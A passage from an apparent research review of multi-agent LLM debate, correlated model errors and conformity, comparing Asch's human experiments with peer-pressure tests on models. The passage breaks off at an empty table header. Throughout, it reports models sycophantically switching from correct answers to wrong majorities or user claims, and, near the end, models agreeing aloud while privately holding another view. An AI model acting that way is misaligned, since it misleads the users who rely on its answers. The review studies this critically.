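These gains don't show that less sycophancy made the answers better, because the rewritten questions were also easier. Some of them did warn agents not to agree with each other without reason. But one puzzle told a story about Wayne, his son Matthew, his father Henry and Matthew's mother Johanna, and asked how Johanna and Henry were related. The new version stated that Wayne is Johanna's husband and Henry is Wayne's father, which is most of the solution. For an arithmetic problem, the new version listed the calculations in order. The rewriting model probably gives this kind of help because it learned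 from earlier rewrites that led agents to the correct answer.

An easier question would reduce measured sycophancy even if the agents were just as inclined to copy each other, because they would agree sooner and have fewer chances to copy. Pitre and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to shorter debates. They also examined wrong answers and failures to agree by hand, and found that misunderstood or ambiguous questions caused most of them. Two tests would help to separate the explanations. One would add only the warning against unreasoned agreement to the original question. The other would give the rewritten question to a single agent, which would have no other agents to copy.

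## Ensembles built from different models

A debate can combine models from different developers instead of giving copies of one model different personas. These models may disagree without being instructed to because they learned from different data. But they can still make the same mistakes, since developers train on much of the same public text and some wrong answers are plausible regardless of training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Someone who combines models from two developers therefore has to check whether they disagree, whereas the psychologists who formed human groups by members' preferences already knew that the members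 did.

### What independence is worth in a vote

Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the models always err on the same questions, accuracy stays at 70%.

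Now suppose that the models are all right or all wrong together on half of the questions and err independently on the other half. The majority is right 70% of the time on the first half and 78.4% on the second, or 74.2% overall. The correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, and voting adds half as much accuracy as it would if all errors were independent.

The variance formula for panels of judges gives a convenient way to express this. *K* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about

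*K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]

independent models. Three models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5, and no number of extra models with the same correlation can bring the total above 1/ρ = 2.

Independent errors can make up for lower accuracy in an ensemble. A majority vote of three models that are each right 72% of the time is right 80.9% of the time if their errors are independent. That is about the same as three models that are each right 81% of the time but always fail together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors were independent, the best ensemble would consist of the most accurate models. In practice errors are correlated, so a less accurate but more varied group sometimes does better.

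### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a test where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to combine the best models. Some of this agreement may be an artifact, because accurate models fail mostly on very hard questions and on questions with a mistake in the answer key, where two models marked wrong for the same answer may both be right.

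Newer models also share many errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports average error correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 frontier models on two sets of questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well models judge which of two replies is better. Frontier judges from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges, so using different providers did not make the errors more independent. Six frontier judges were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

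The correlation between a frontier judge and a judge with publicly available weights was only 0.07. But the frontier judges were generally more accurate, and the mixture of judges with the most independent evidence didn't always get the most votes right. Someone choosing a critic may have to accept lower accuracy to get more independence.

Average correlations can also understate how often all the models fail together. All 15 frontier models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in the other. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted about 0.5 and 1 such questions, respectively. The gap remained with only one model per developer, though mistakes in the answer key could again account for some of it.

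Correlation depends heavily on the models and the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, but about 0.90 among eight other models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1–0.3 as typical for people. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will have identical errors whatever happens, even if they reasoned independently.

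*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) directly compared copies of one model with different models on estimation problems. The errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 if they came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different ones. At these correlations, thirty answers are worth about 1.1 independent answers if they come from one model and 1.65 if they come from different models, so using different models helps, but much less than you would expect from the number of models.

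Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but the weaker models' votes presumably lowered the vote's accuracy too. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge, since 15 random guessers would include a correct answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

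### Why debate between copies has no expected gain

In Choi and colleagues' model, agents tally their peers' answers, but on average this doesn't increase their belief in the correct answer. That belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value.

Choi and colleagues compare debate to Pólya's urn. An urn contains seven white balls and three black ones, and you draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same color. The expected share of white balls is still 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 70%. But if the first few draws are black, black becomes more likely in later draws. In the same way, a debate can produce strong agreement without making the correct answer any more likely.

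Besides assuming that agents count answers and never weigh arguments, the result depends on two conditions:

- An agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds if all the agents start with the same beliefs and read everyone's answers.
- Agents choose answers at random in proportion to their beliefs.

Voting among copies of a model can do better than a single copy because it averages out the randomness in their answers. If the correct answer is each copy's most likely one, a large enough vote will almost certainly find it. But voting can't correct the error when the wrong answer is the most likely one. If each copy has a 40% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, five copies will have a correct majority only 32% of the time. Adding a different model could help if that model is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one.

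Different models don't satisfy the first condition, so their individual beliefs can shift. Suppose one model puts 80% of its belief on the correct answer and another puts 40%. Each starts with tallies that sum to 10, then adds both models' answers to them. Their expected beliefs in the correct answer become 76.7% and 43.3%, so the stronger model gets worse and the weaker one improves, while the average stays at 60%.

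The average can rise if the better model is harder to sway. If its tallies sum to 20 and the weaker model's sum to 5, the expected average after one round is 62%. If the weaker model has the larger tallies, the expected average falls to 58%. In this simplified account, debate between different models helps when the more accurate model is also more confident.

Real debates fit the theory only roughly. When copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated for five rounds, their average accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less on four of seven tests. But it fell by four or five points on two arithmetic tests and from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On those three tests, debate seems to have done more harm than the theory predicts.

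Choi and colleagues also found that whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program reads the agents' answers. On school math problems, debate beat voting 75% to 67% when they used Du and colleagues' method of reading answers, but voting beat debate 94% to 89% when they required every agent to state its final answer in a fixed format. This may explain part of the disagreement between the two papers.

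### Same-model panels and revision without peers

Agents in a debate get a chance to reconsider as well as a look at other answers. To separate these effects, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used panels of ten copies of a small model under three conditions. In debates, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning before revising its own. In isolated self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. Every condition ended with a vote. The table gives accuracy in percent after three rounds on hard versions of a math test and a knowledge test:

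| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Math, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Math, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Knowledge, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

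Debate scored lower than self-correction in every row, though the differences for Llama could easily be chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. On math, copies of Qwen did slightly better without reading each other's answers than they did in debate, so comparing debate only with a single answer would have wrongly attributed a 33-point gain to it.

The harm was greatest for Ministral on math, where agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. On the knowledge test, Qwen agents gave the answer that had previously been most common on the panel 85.5% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this sycophancy, but some of these agents would probably have given that answer anyway, and others may have been right to switch.

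Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, reached a more favorable result with three copies of a model. In 6,525 debates, nearly all with three small models, debate turned 804 wrong majorities into correct ones and 251 correct majorities into wrong ones. Debate therefore beat voting, which keeps the original majority, by about 8.5 percentage points.

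The comparison favored debate in two ways. With up to ten options, three agents could each give a different answer, and the program broke such ties alphabetically. A debate also produced 12 answers, while the vote used only three.

Li and colleagues then ran a follow-up in which agents revised their answers after seeing either their peers' responses (debate) or only their own (private revision). When ties counted as wrong, debate was 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate across 12 settings. When ties got the average credit for a random choice, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favor of debate to 0.4 in favor of private revision. Peers therefore seem to have helped mostly by getting the agents to settle on one answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna broke ties using the agents' stated confidence, which may be one reason they found no such benefit.

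The follow-up included 11 settings with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In every setting, debate lost some correct majorities and corrected some wrong ones. With gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, for example, it lost 43 of 1,384 correct majorities and corrected 78 of 488 wrong ones. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the balance of losses and corrections may be different for the best current models.

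### Gains from mixing and gains from a stronger model

A group of different models can beat a group of copies of one model just because it contains a better model. A test of whether diversity itself helps should therefore check whether the mixed group beats its best member when that member generates as many answers as the whole group.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, argue that debates should mix models. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on nine benchmarks of knowledge, math and programming. Each time an agent in a mixed debate had to write something, the program chose one of the two models at random. The table gives average accuracy in percent for four debate methods:

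| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Du and colleagues | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing models improved every debate method by 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of the two single-model debates. But compared with GPT-4o-mini alone, mixing gained about two points with the two simpler methods, made almost no difference with ChatEval and lost 1.7 points with AgentVerse. The gains came largely from questions that only one of the models could solve, which is some evidence that diversity helps.

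The benefit looks smaller against methods without debate. A single GPT-4o-mini told to think step by step averaged 77.0% on the same nine benchmarks, slightly above the best mixed debate. On the seven where voting was possible, sampling GPT-4o-mini repeatedly and taking the most common answer averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for that debate. The comparison is imperfect because the debate prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and adding that request improved the debate's results. Still, the paper's results don't show that debate between two models works better than taking the most common of several answers from the stronger one.

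Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, are more pessimistic about mixing. They had groups of three debate for two rounds, using GPT-4o-mini, the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and the still weaker Mistral-7B. The table shows the accuracy of the majority answer before and after debate, in percent:

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | School math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPTs | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
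| Two GPTs, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One GPT, two Llamas | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT, two Mistrals | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Three Llamas | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llamas, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Replacing one of three Llamas with a Mistral lowered final accuracy by 8 to 14 points. More than half of this loss appeared in the vote before the debate, because Mistral gave more wrong answers. The rest came from the debate. Many of the smaller changes in the table could be chance, since each of the five runs used only 100 questions per test.

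Debate improved the accuracy of a group of one GPT and two Llamas on MMLU and math, presumably because the Llamas adopted some of the GPT's correct answers. But a single GPT did better than the group, scoring 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on math. The gain came from adding a stronger model, so it is weak evidence for the value of disagreement.

Across Wynn and colleagues' experiments, agents that changed their answers moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling agents to maximize their total payoff, with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Harmful switches didn't become less common, and in many cases became more common.

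Pulipaka and colleagues had much more success when they told newer assistants to put accuracy first with users. The agents in Wynn's debates may have been too weak to follow the instruction, or they may already have been trying to be accurate. Rewarding an agent for being right won't help if it sincerely mistakes a peer's bad argument for a good one. Some of these switches would then be errors of judgment, not sycophancy.

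Newer comparisons mostly support mixing models in votes more than in debates. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most debates between different models scored between the best and worst groups made of copies of one model. In one comparison, a mixed group scored 61.9%, while the best group of copies scored 62.6% and the worst 29.3%. Mixing can therefore be sensible for someone who doesn't know which model is best, even if it rarely beats using copies of the best one.

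*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with voting, using the same amount of computation for each. Three different small models either debated for three rounds or gave a total of nine separate answers, which were put to a vote. Debate didn't beat voting. Final accuracy depended mainly on the members' ability. Teams of strong models reached 93.7%, medium ones 87.0% and weak ones 75.6%. Adding more model families made no difference once ability was taken into account.

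However, votes from several different small models beat the best single model substantially. A vote can help when its members have similar abilities and hurt when weak members outnumber strong ones, which could explain the apparent conflict with the Colombian law result. Yao and colleagues' debates between Qwen and Llama also suggest that extra disagreement is useful only with a good way to resolve it.

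### Mixing models on questions of value

When a question has a right answer, disagreement is useful only for finding it. But on a policy question, people may want to know which options different values support, and agreement can hide that.

Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, simulated debates about child welfare and housing policy. Three agents argued for different options, and seven evaluators then read the debate and ranked the options. Each evaluator's prompt gave it a value to prioritize, such as security or simplicity. In some runs, all the agents were copies of Mistral-7B, while in others each evaluator was a different small model.

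Sela measured how concentrated the evaluators' first choices were, on a scale where 100% means all seven agreed. Concentration was lower with different models than with copies of one model, falling from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. The largest bloc shrank from about 5.6 to 4.5 of the seven evaluators on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. On the housing question, public housing won 23 of 25 runs with copies. With different models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12 and deregulation won 3, with 5 ties.

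Lower concentration doesn't necessarily mean better disagreement, because a measure of spread can't distinguish reasoned differences from noise. If seven evaluators chose among three options at random, the largest bloc would average about 3.7, so the votes on housing were spread slightly more evenly than random votes would be. But the evaluators weren't just guessing, because each value tended to lead to the same option across runs.

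Sela therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value. In about 34% of the cases where two values should conflict, both evaluators reasoned from their values and disagreed. Sela calls this "authentic disagreement", but by this report's definitions it is at least partly assigned, because the values came from a prompt. The models themselves may also have mattered, since three evaluators given the same value, security, often reasoned differently.

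The experiment leaves it unclear how much of the effect comes from diversity. The only single-model baseline was Mistral-7B, and copies of another model might have agreed less. Sela also tested the models beforehand and gave each role to the one whose vocabulary fitted it best, so the mixed panel may have benefited from better role assignments as well as more variety. A fairer comparison would test a single-model panel for each of the seven models and assign roles at random in the mixed panels.

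The evaluators also never saw each other's answers, so the main results don't show that different models resist pressure from their peers. In an earlier version of the system, evaluators read summaries of everyone's criticisms before reconsidering. They tended to move to whichever option nobody had criticized, even if none of them had originally supported it. Showing each evaluator only the objection most relevant to its value didn't solve the problem. These small models either kept their position unchanged or gave it up entirely.

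Discussion also reduced variety in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), where five agents from different model families worked on creative tasks. Compared with voting, debate raised quality scores from 79.2 to 85.6 on one task and from 78.8 to 84.1 on another, but lowered diversity scores from 3.41 to 3.29 and from 2.89 to 2.63. A modified procedure designed to protect diversity raised the diversity scores to 3.91 and 3.08 with about the same quality.

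## A single dissenter against a wrong majority

In a debate, every agent can influence every other, so it is hard to tell what one objection contributes. This is easier in a conformity experiment, where one participant answers after hearing everyone else's scripted answers, because researchers can change one of those answers and keep the rest the same.

### Asch's partners

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked groups of seven to nine students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working with him and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The 123 participants who faced a unanimous majority made mistakes 36.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for people judging the lines alone.

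Participants made errors on 3.6% of trials with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, but adding more opponents made little difference. When one partner broke the majority's unanimity by giving correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority, or about 9%. FORRT's *Conformity* gives a larger drop, from 32% to 5%.

In Asch's experiments, some of the partners were ordinary participants who didn't know that the majority had been told to answer wrongly, and others were told to answer correctly. Asch therefore had both authentic and assigned dissenters, but he reports one result for both.

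He also tested partners who gave a different wrong answer from the majority. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose a less wrong one, the majority's influence fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate. When the dissenter chose the worst line and the majority chose a less wrong one, errors fell to 9%. A glaringly wrong dissenter therefore seems to have helped about as much as a correct one, which fits Nemeth's claim that dissent can help even when it is mistaken. A slightly wrong dissenter helped less, perhaps because the dissenter's answer was a tempting compromise.

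The benefit depended on the partner continuing to disagree with the majority. In another experiment, 18 of 27 participants never gave in during six trials with a correct partner. When the partner then joined the majority, participants' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less if the partner left for an appointment instead. If models react similarly, a dissenter that gives in halfway through a debate may be little better than none. An assigned dissenter told to stand firm could have an advantage, as long as it follows that instruction.

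### A correct dissenter and an 8-billion-parameter model

Kumarappan and Mujoo ran a similar experiment in *Not Just RLHF* on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. They used 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy that the model answered confidently and correctly on its own. They then showed it three other models arguing for the same wrong answer, in one of three formats that put the peers' answers in different parts of its input.

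The model switched to the wrong answer on 76% of questions in one format and 98% in the other two. When one of the three peers argued for the correct answer instead, these rates fell to 5%, 24.5% and 44%, respectively.

This change removes a wrong voice as well as adding a correct one, and it leaves the dissenter with only two opponents. Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried larger groups. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model switched, for the format with the weakest pressure and one of the stronger ones:

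| Number of peers | Weakest format, all wrong | Weakest format, one correct | Stronger format, all wrong | Stronger format, one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.8 | 5.3 | 97.8 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 80.3 | 12.8 | 97.5 | 60.3 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 16.5 | 97.3 | 71.0 |
| 6 | 78.0 | 20.0 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

In the weakest format, the model behaved much like Asch's participants, and one dissenter removed most of the pressure even against five wrong peers. In the stronger format, the proportion of wrong peers mattered more. With one dissenter against five, the model was still wrong on 74% of the questions it knew the answer to.

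The percentages are also indirect. The researchers used the model's internal activity, not its written answers, to estimate whether it was closer to the right answer or the wrong one when the prompt forced an immediate choice. Without that forced choice, a correct dissenter among four peers reduced switching from 68% to 36%. This second measure is rough, since it counted 8% of answers as switched even when all four peers were right.

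To find out how the dissenter helped, Kumarappan and Mujoo copied the model's internal state from one run into the middle of another, on 50 questions. Against a unanimous wrong majority, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 18%. Copying in the state from a run with a dissenter raised this to 60%, and using the state from a run without peers raised it to about 75%. So a dissenter keeps the model fairly close to the state it is in when it answers alone. This may be because the dissenter prevents the majority's pressure from affecting the model, or the copied state may simply have carried the correct answer that the dissenter named. Repeating the test with a dissenter that names a different wrong answer would help distinguish these explanations.

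### Models that were unmoved by a correct ally

A later experiment mostly found no benefit from a single dissenter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, scoring only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. Each of seven peers gave a letter without any argument, and a label such as "Group Blue" or "human participant" placed the peer in the model's own group or in another one. When all seven peers came from the model's own group, the model adopted their wrong answer 16.7% of the time if they were unanimous and 16.4% if one of them gave the correct answer. When all seven came from the other group, the rates were 7.6% and 8.3%. The dissenter made no significant difference in either case.

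Soffer and colleagues cite earlier studies that also conflict with each other. Bellina and colleagues found that even a small share of correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, but Liu and colleagues found that a single correct ally increased conformity in most models on multiple-choice questions.

The number of opponents probably doesn't explain the difference from Kumarappan and Mujoo's result, since their dissenter was still effective against five peers in the weakest format. Their dissenter argued for its answer, or at least announced that it disagreed, whereas Soffer's ally was only a different letter in the middle of a list, which a model may not treat as an objection. Soffer's models also conformed much less to begin with, so a dissenter had less to correct, although a fall from 17% to 5% would still have been possible.

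I would expect neither result to settle what the best current models do.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but did not include a dissenter. The models chose words to fill blanks in ten sentences, first alone and then after seeing other participants' choices.

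All six models conformed, but mostly to answers they already found plausible. When ten participants chose a word that the model already sometimes used, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 30 points for an unused word close in meaning to the model's most common choice, and zero for one with a distant meaning. Choosing a near-synonym is hardly an error, so these results don't show that the models would abandon correct factual answers.

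### Instructions to resist, and the role of human feedback

Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried five instructions, which are simpler than adding a dissenter. The best one was to be skeptical of claims about what other models had said and to check those claims. It reduced switching from 76% to 11%, almost as much as a dissenter did. But it generalized poorly to two other kinds of pressure, where it reduced switching by only 28 and 14 percentage points.

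They conclude that dissent is the more general remedy, but the comparison is uneven. They tested the dissenter in different formats and the instruction against different claims. The instruction did worst in a case with no peers, where a dissenter would have had no majority to oppose. Newer models may also follow such instructions better, as the assistants tested by Pulipaka and colleagues did with users.

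Researchers often blame sycophancy on training with human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. To test this, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions further trained on instructions and human feedback. They tested four model families under three kinds of pressure, using questions that both versions could answer. The base model conformed at least as much as the tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In one of them, a Qwen base model switched its answer on 92% of questions and its tuned version on 38%.

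Human feedback can't have created a tendency that exists before it, but it could still make the tendency worse. This is possible because tuning combines several kinds of training, and one could increase conformity while another reduces it by more. The paper cites a formal argument by Shapira and colleagues that human feedback amplifies an existing tendency. Base models may conform for a different reason. A text in which three sources give the same answer will probably continue with that answer, so a model that predicts text well should repeat it.

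Conformity to peers may also have different causes from sycophancy toward users. Soffer and colleagues point out that human feedback rewards a model for pleasing users, not peers.

### Wrong dissenters

An older experiment tested both peers and users. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed small Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models a group of peers who all gave the same wrong answer, then added a participant who gave a different wrong answer. They called this participant a devil's advocate, though it gave no arguments and the model was not told that the participant had a role. Adding it clearly reduced conformity in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2, which were already more resistant. When the peers all chose wrong answers at random, Llama 3's accuracy stayed about the same however many peers there were. The harm seems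 to have come from the peers' agreement rather than the number of wrong answers.

A dissenting answer also seemed to reduce sycophancy toward users. Zhu and colleagues took trivia questions that Llama-3-8B could answer and had the user state a wrong belief. In the base model, adding a second wrong answer reduced sycophantic answers from 63.2% to 41.4% and raised correct answers from 36.8% to 57.8%. In the tuned version, sycophantic answers fell from 25.2% to 12.4% and correct answers rose from 74.8% to 87.6%.

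Dissent probably did not cause this. In the paper's example, a user asks for the Latin term for "word for word" and trusts that it must be "Literalis". In the version with a devil's advocate, the same user trusts that it must be "Literalis or Fidelis". Nobody disagrees with the user in that version. The user is just less certain, which gives a model less reason to defer.

The paper's description also suggests that the researchers added the second answer only to questions on which the model had already given in. If so, the rate of sycophancy could fall but not rise, because they never tested whether a second wrong answer would mislead the model on the other questions.

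A wrong dissenter is probably riskier when its answer is more plausible. The frontier models tested by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou moved toward words close to their own choice and almost never toward distant ones. An obviously wrong dissenter might therefore break a majority's unanimity without persuading the model, as in Asch's experiment, while a subtly wrong one might lead the model to replace one error with another.

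### Dissenters who don't know the answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter always supported the correct answer because the researchers knew what it was, but in practice someone who knew the answer wouldn't need a dissenter. Suppose a majority is wrong on 30 of 100 questions with four options, and a devil's advocate picks one of the other three options at random. It will name the correct answer on about 10 of those 30 questions and another wrong answer on about 20, and it will also object to the majority on the 70 questions the majority got right.

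Those 70 objections may do little harm if the listener already knows the answer. In one of the stronger formats, a single wrong peer among three correct ones made Kumarappan and Mujoo's model switch on only 0.25% of questions. But a model should ignore its peers on questions it can answer alone, and hiding their answers would protect it at least as well as a dissenter would. Peers are most useful on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, and these experiments left those questions out.

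Suppose a model disagrees with a majority on 20 questions, of which the majority is right on 12 and the model on 8. If the model gives in 75% of the time, it gets

0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11

questions right. If an advocate that always objects reduces this to 5%, the model gets only 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.2 right. If the majority had been right on 4 questions and the model on 16, the same advocate would have raised the number from 7 to 15.4.

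Greater independence does seem to make models resist correct majorities as well as wrong ones. Soffer and colleagues cite a finding by Qu and colleagues that step-by-step reasoning makes models less likely to accept a consensus, whether it is wrong or correct. A dissenter that objects mostly when the majority is wrong would avoid much of this problem. This is a reason to prefer a model with its own view over one assigned to disagree, provided the first doesn't share the majority's errors.

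### What the listener knows about the dissenter

Kumarappan and Mujoo assigned the successful dissent in their experiment by instructing small models to argue for the correct answer, so an objection doesn't have to be sincere to protect a model. But the listening model wasn't told about the instruction, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model discounts dissent when told it was assigned, as Nemeth's participants seemed to.

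Soffer and colleagues came closer to testing this, although they labeled each peer by group, not by sincerity. When a wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. When the majority belonged to the other group, an ally from the model's own group reduced it from 7.6% to 5.2%.

Models also followed a wrong majority more often when the prompt described its members as safety-aligned (19.6%) than when it gave no label (13.3%) or described them as not safety-aligned (6.2%). A model that responds to an unverified sentence about its peers might also respond to a sentence saying that a dissenter was only playing a role. That effect could be small in models that reason before answering, because reasoning halved conformity to an unlabeled majority and removed most of the effects of group labels.

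A direct test would show a model the same objection with different descriptions of the dissenter. One description would say that the dissenter disagreed unprompted, another that it was told to disagree whatever the majority said, and a third would give no reason. The majority should be right on some of the questions. A model that weighs evidence well should discount the dissenter that had to disagree, unless its argument is good. If the description made no difference, developers would gain nothing by hiding from models which of their peers are devil's advocates.

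## Models that keep a private view while agreeing aloud

A model that agrees aloud with its group may still privately disagree. Revealing that disagreement would give the group authentic dissent without adding a new dissenter or assigning anyone a position. This helps only if the model holds a different view from the one it states, and if its private view is right more often than the stated one. In recent experiments, both conditions held for some models and failed for others.

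### Unvoiced disagreement with a user

*Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models (two Llamas and four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each model answered the questions in a neutral prompt that didn't suggest an answer. In a separate prompt, a user claimed that a particular wrong option was right, and the model had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". A model privately disagreed with the user if it chose a different option in the neutral prompt, and it was sycophantic if it endorsed the user's claim anyway.

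Suppose a model's own answers differ from the user's on 80 of 100 questions, but it endorses the user's claim on 20 of those 80. Its sycophancy score is 25%. The 20 questions on which their answers match don't count, because the model chose the user's option without any pressure. The score doesn't require an answer key, so researchers could also use it on questions of opinion.

This comparison probably overstates sycophancy somewhat. A small model may slightly prefer option A to option B and then accept B when someone asks about B alone, without deferring to anyone. Repeating the second prompt without the user's endorsement would show how often this happens.

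The six models then discussed each claim over several rounds, seeing only one another's one-word verdicts. In some discussions, the prompt also rated each peer on a four-step scale from least to very sycophantic, using scores from a separate set of 250 questions. Labels based on how the models behaved on their own raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points over discussion without labels. The smallest Llama gained 22 points. Accuracy rose during discussions with labels but fell without them. On a conference poster, Kasprova and colleagues also report a gain of 14% on 15 subjects not used to calculate the scores.

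The labels seem to have worked by reducing the influence of the most sycophantic models. When the smallest Llama changed its verdict to match a peer, the larger Llama accounted for 21% of the matches without labels and 10% with them. Models seem responsive to this kind of information. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, described the source of an argument to three small models and found that a good or poor track record mattered more than whether the source was a professor. The models presumably couldn't check the description, so a false label might influence them just as much.

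Other agents would still be wrong to discount a sycophantic peer altogether. Suppose it endorses 95% of a user's true claims and 50% of the false ones. Its agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9), while its disagreement is strong evidence that the claim is false (0.5/0.05 = 10). The ideal label would lead other agents to give this peer's objections more weight than its agreement.

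The biggest problem with the experiment is that the user was always wrong, so "incorrect" was always the right verdict. A devil's advocate that objected to everything would have scored 100%, and any prompt that made agents more suspicious of the user would have raised accuracy. Random labels didn't do as well as real ones, so the content of the labels probably mattered, but it is unclear whether the real labels would help with a user who is right half the time.

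### Internal traces of an abandoned answer

A neutral question shows how a model answers without pressure, but not whether any of that answer remains inside the model after it gives in to pressure. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested for this in four models with publicly available weights, using questions that need an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain and then its capital, Madrid. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. If the model switched to Rome, the researchers checked whether its internal activity still represented Spain, which nobody had mentioned.

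The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity partway through a model into words the model is poised to produce. They counted Spain as present if it was among the top 100 candidates in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, then subtracted the rate at which an unrelated country appeared, to allow for chance.

They also tested what happened when the model couldn't see its own first answer, by replacing it with a note that it had submitted one. In a third version, the model answered for the first time after hearing its peers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model gave in, followed by the size of the trace in percentage points above the control:

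| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Gave in, no first answer | Trace, first answer visible | Trace, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
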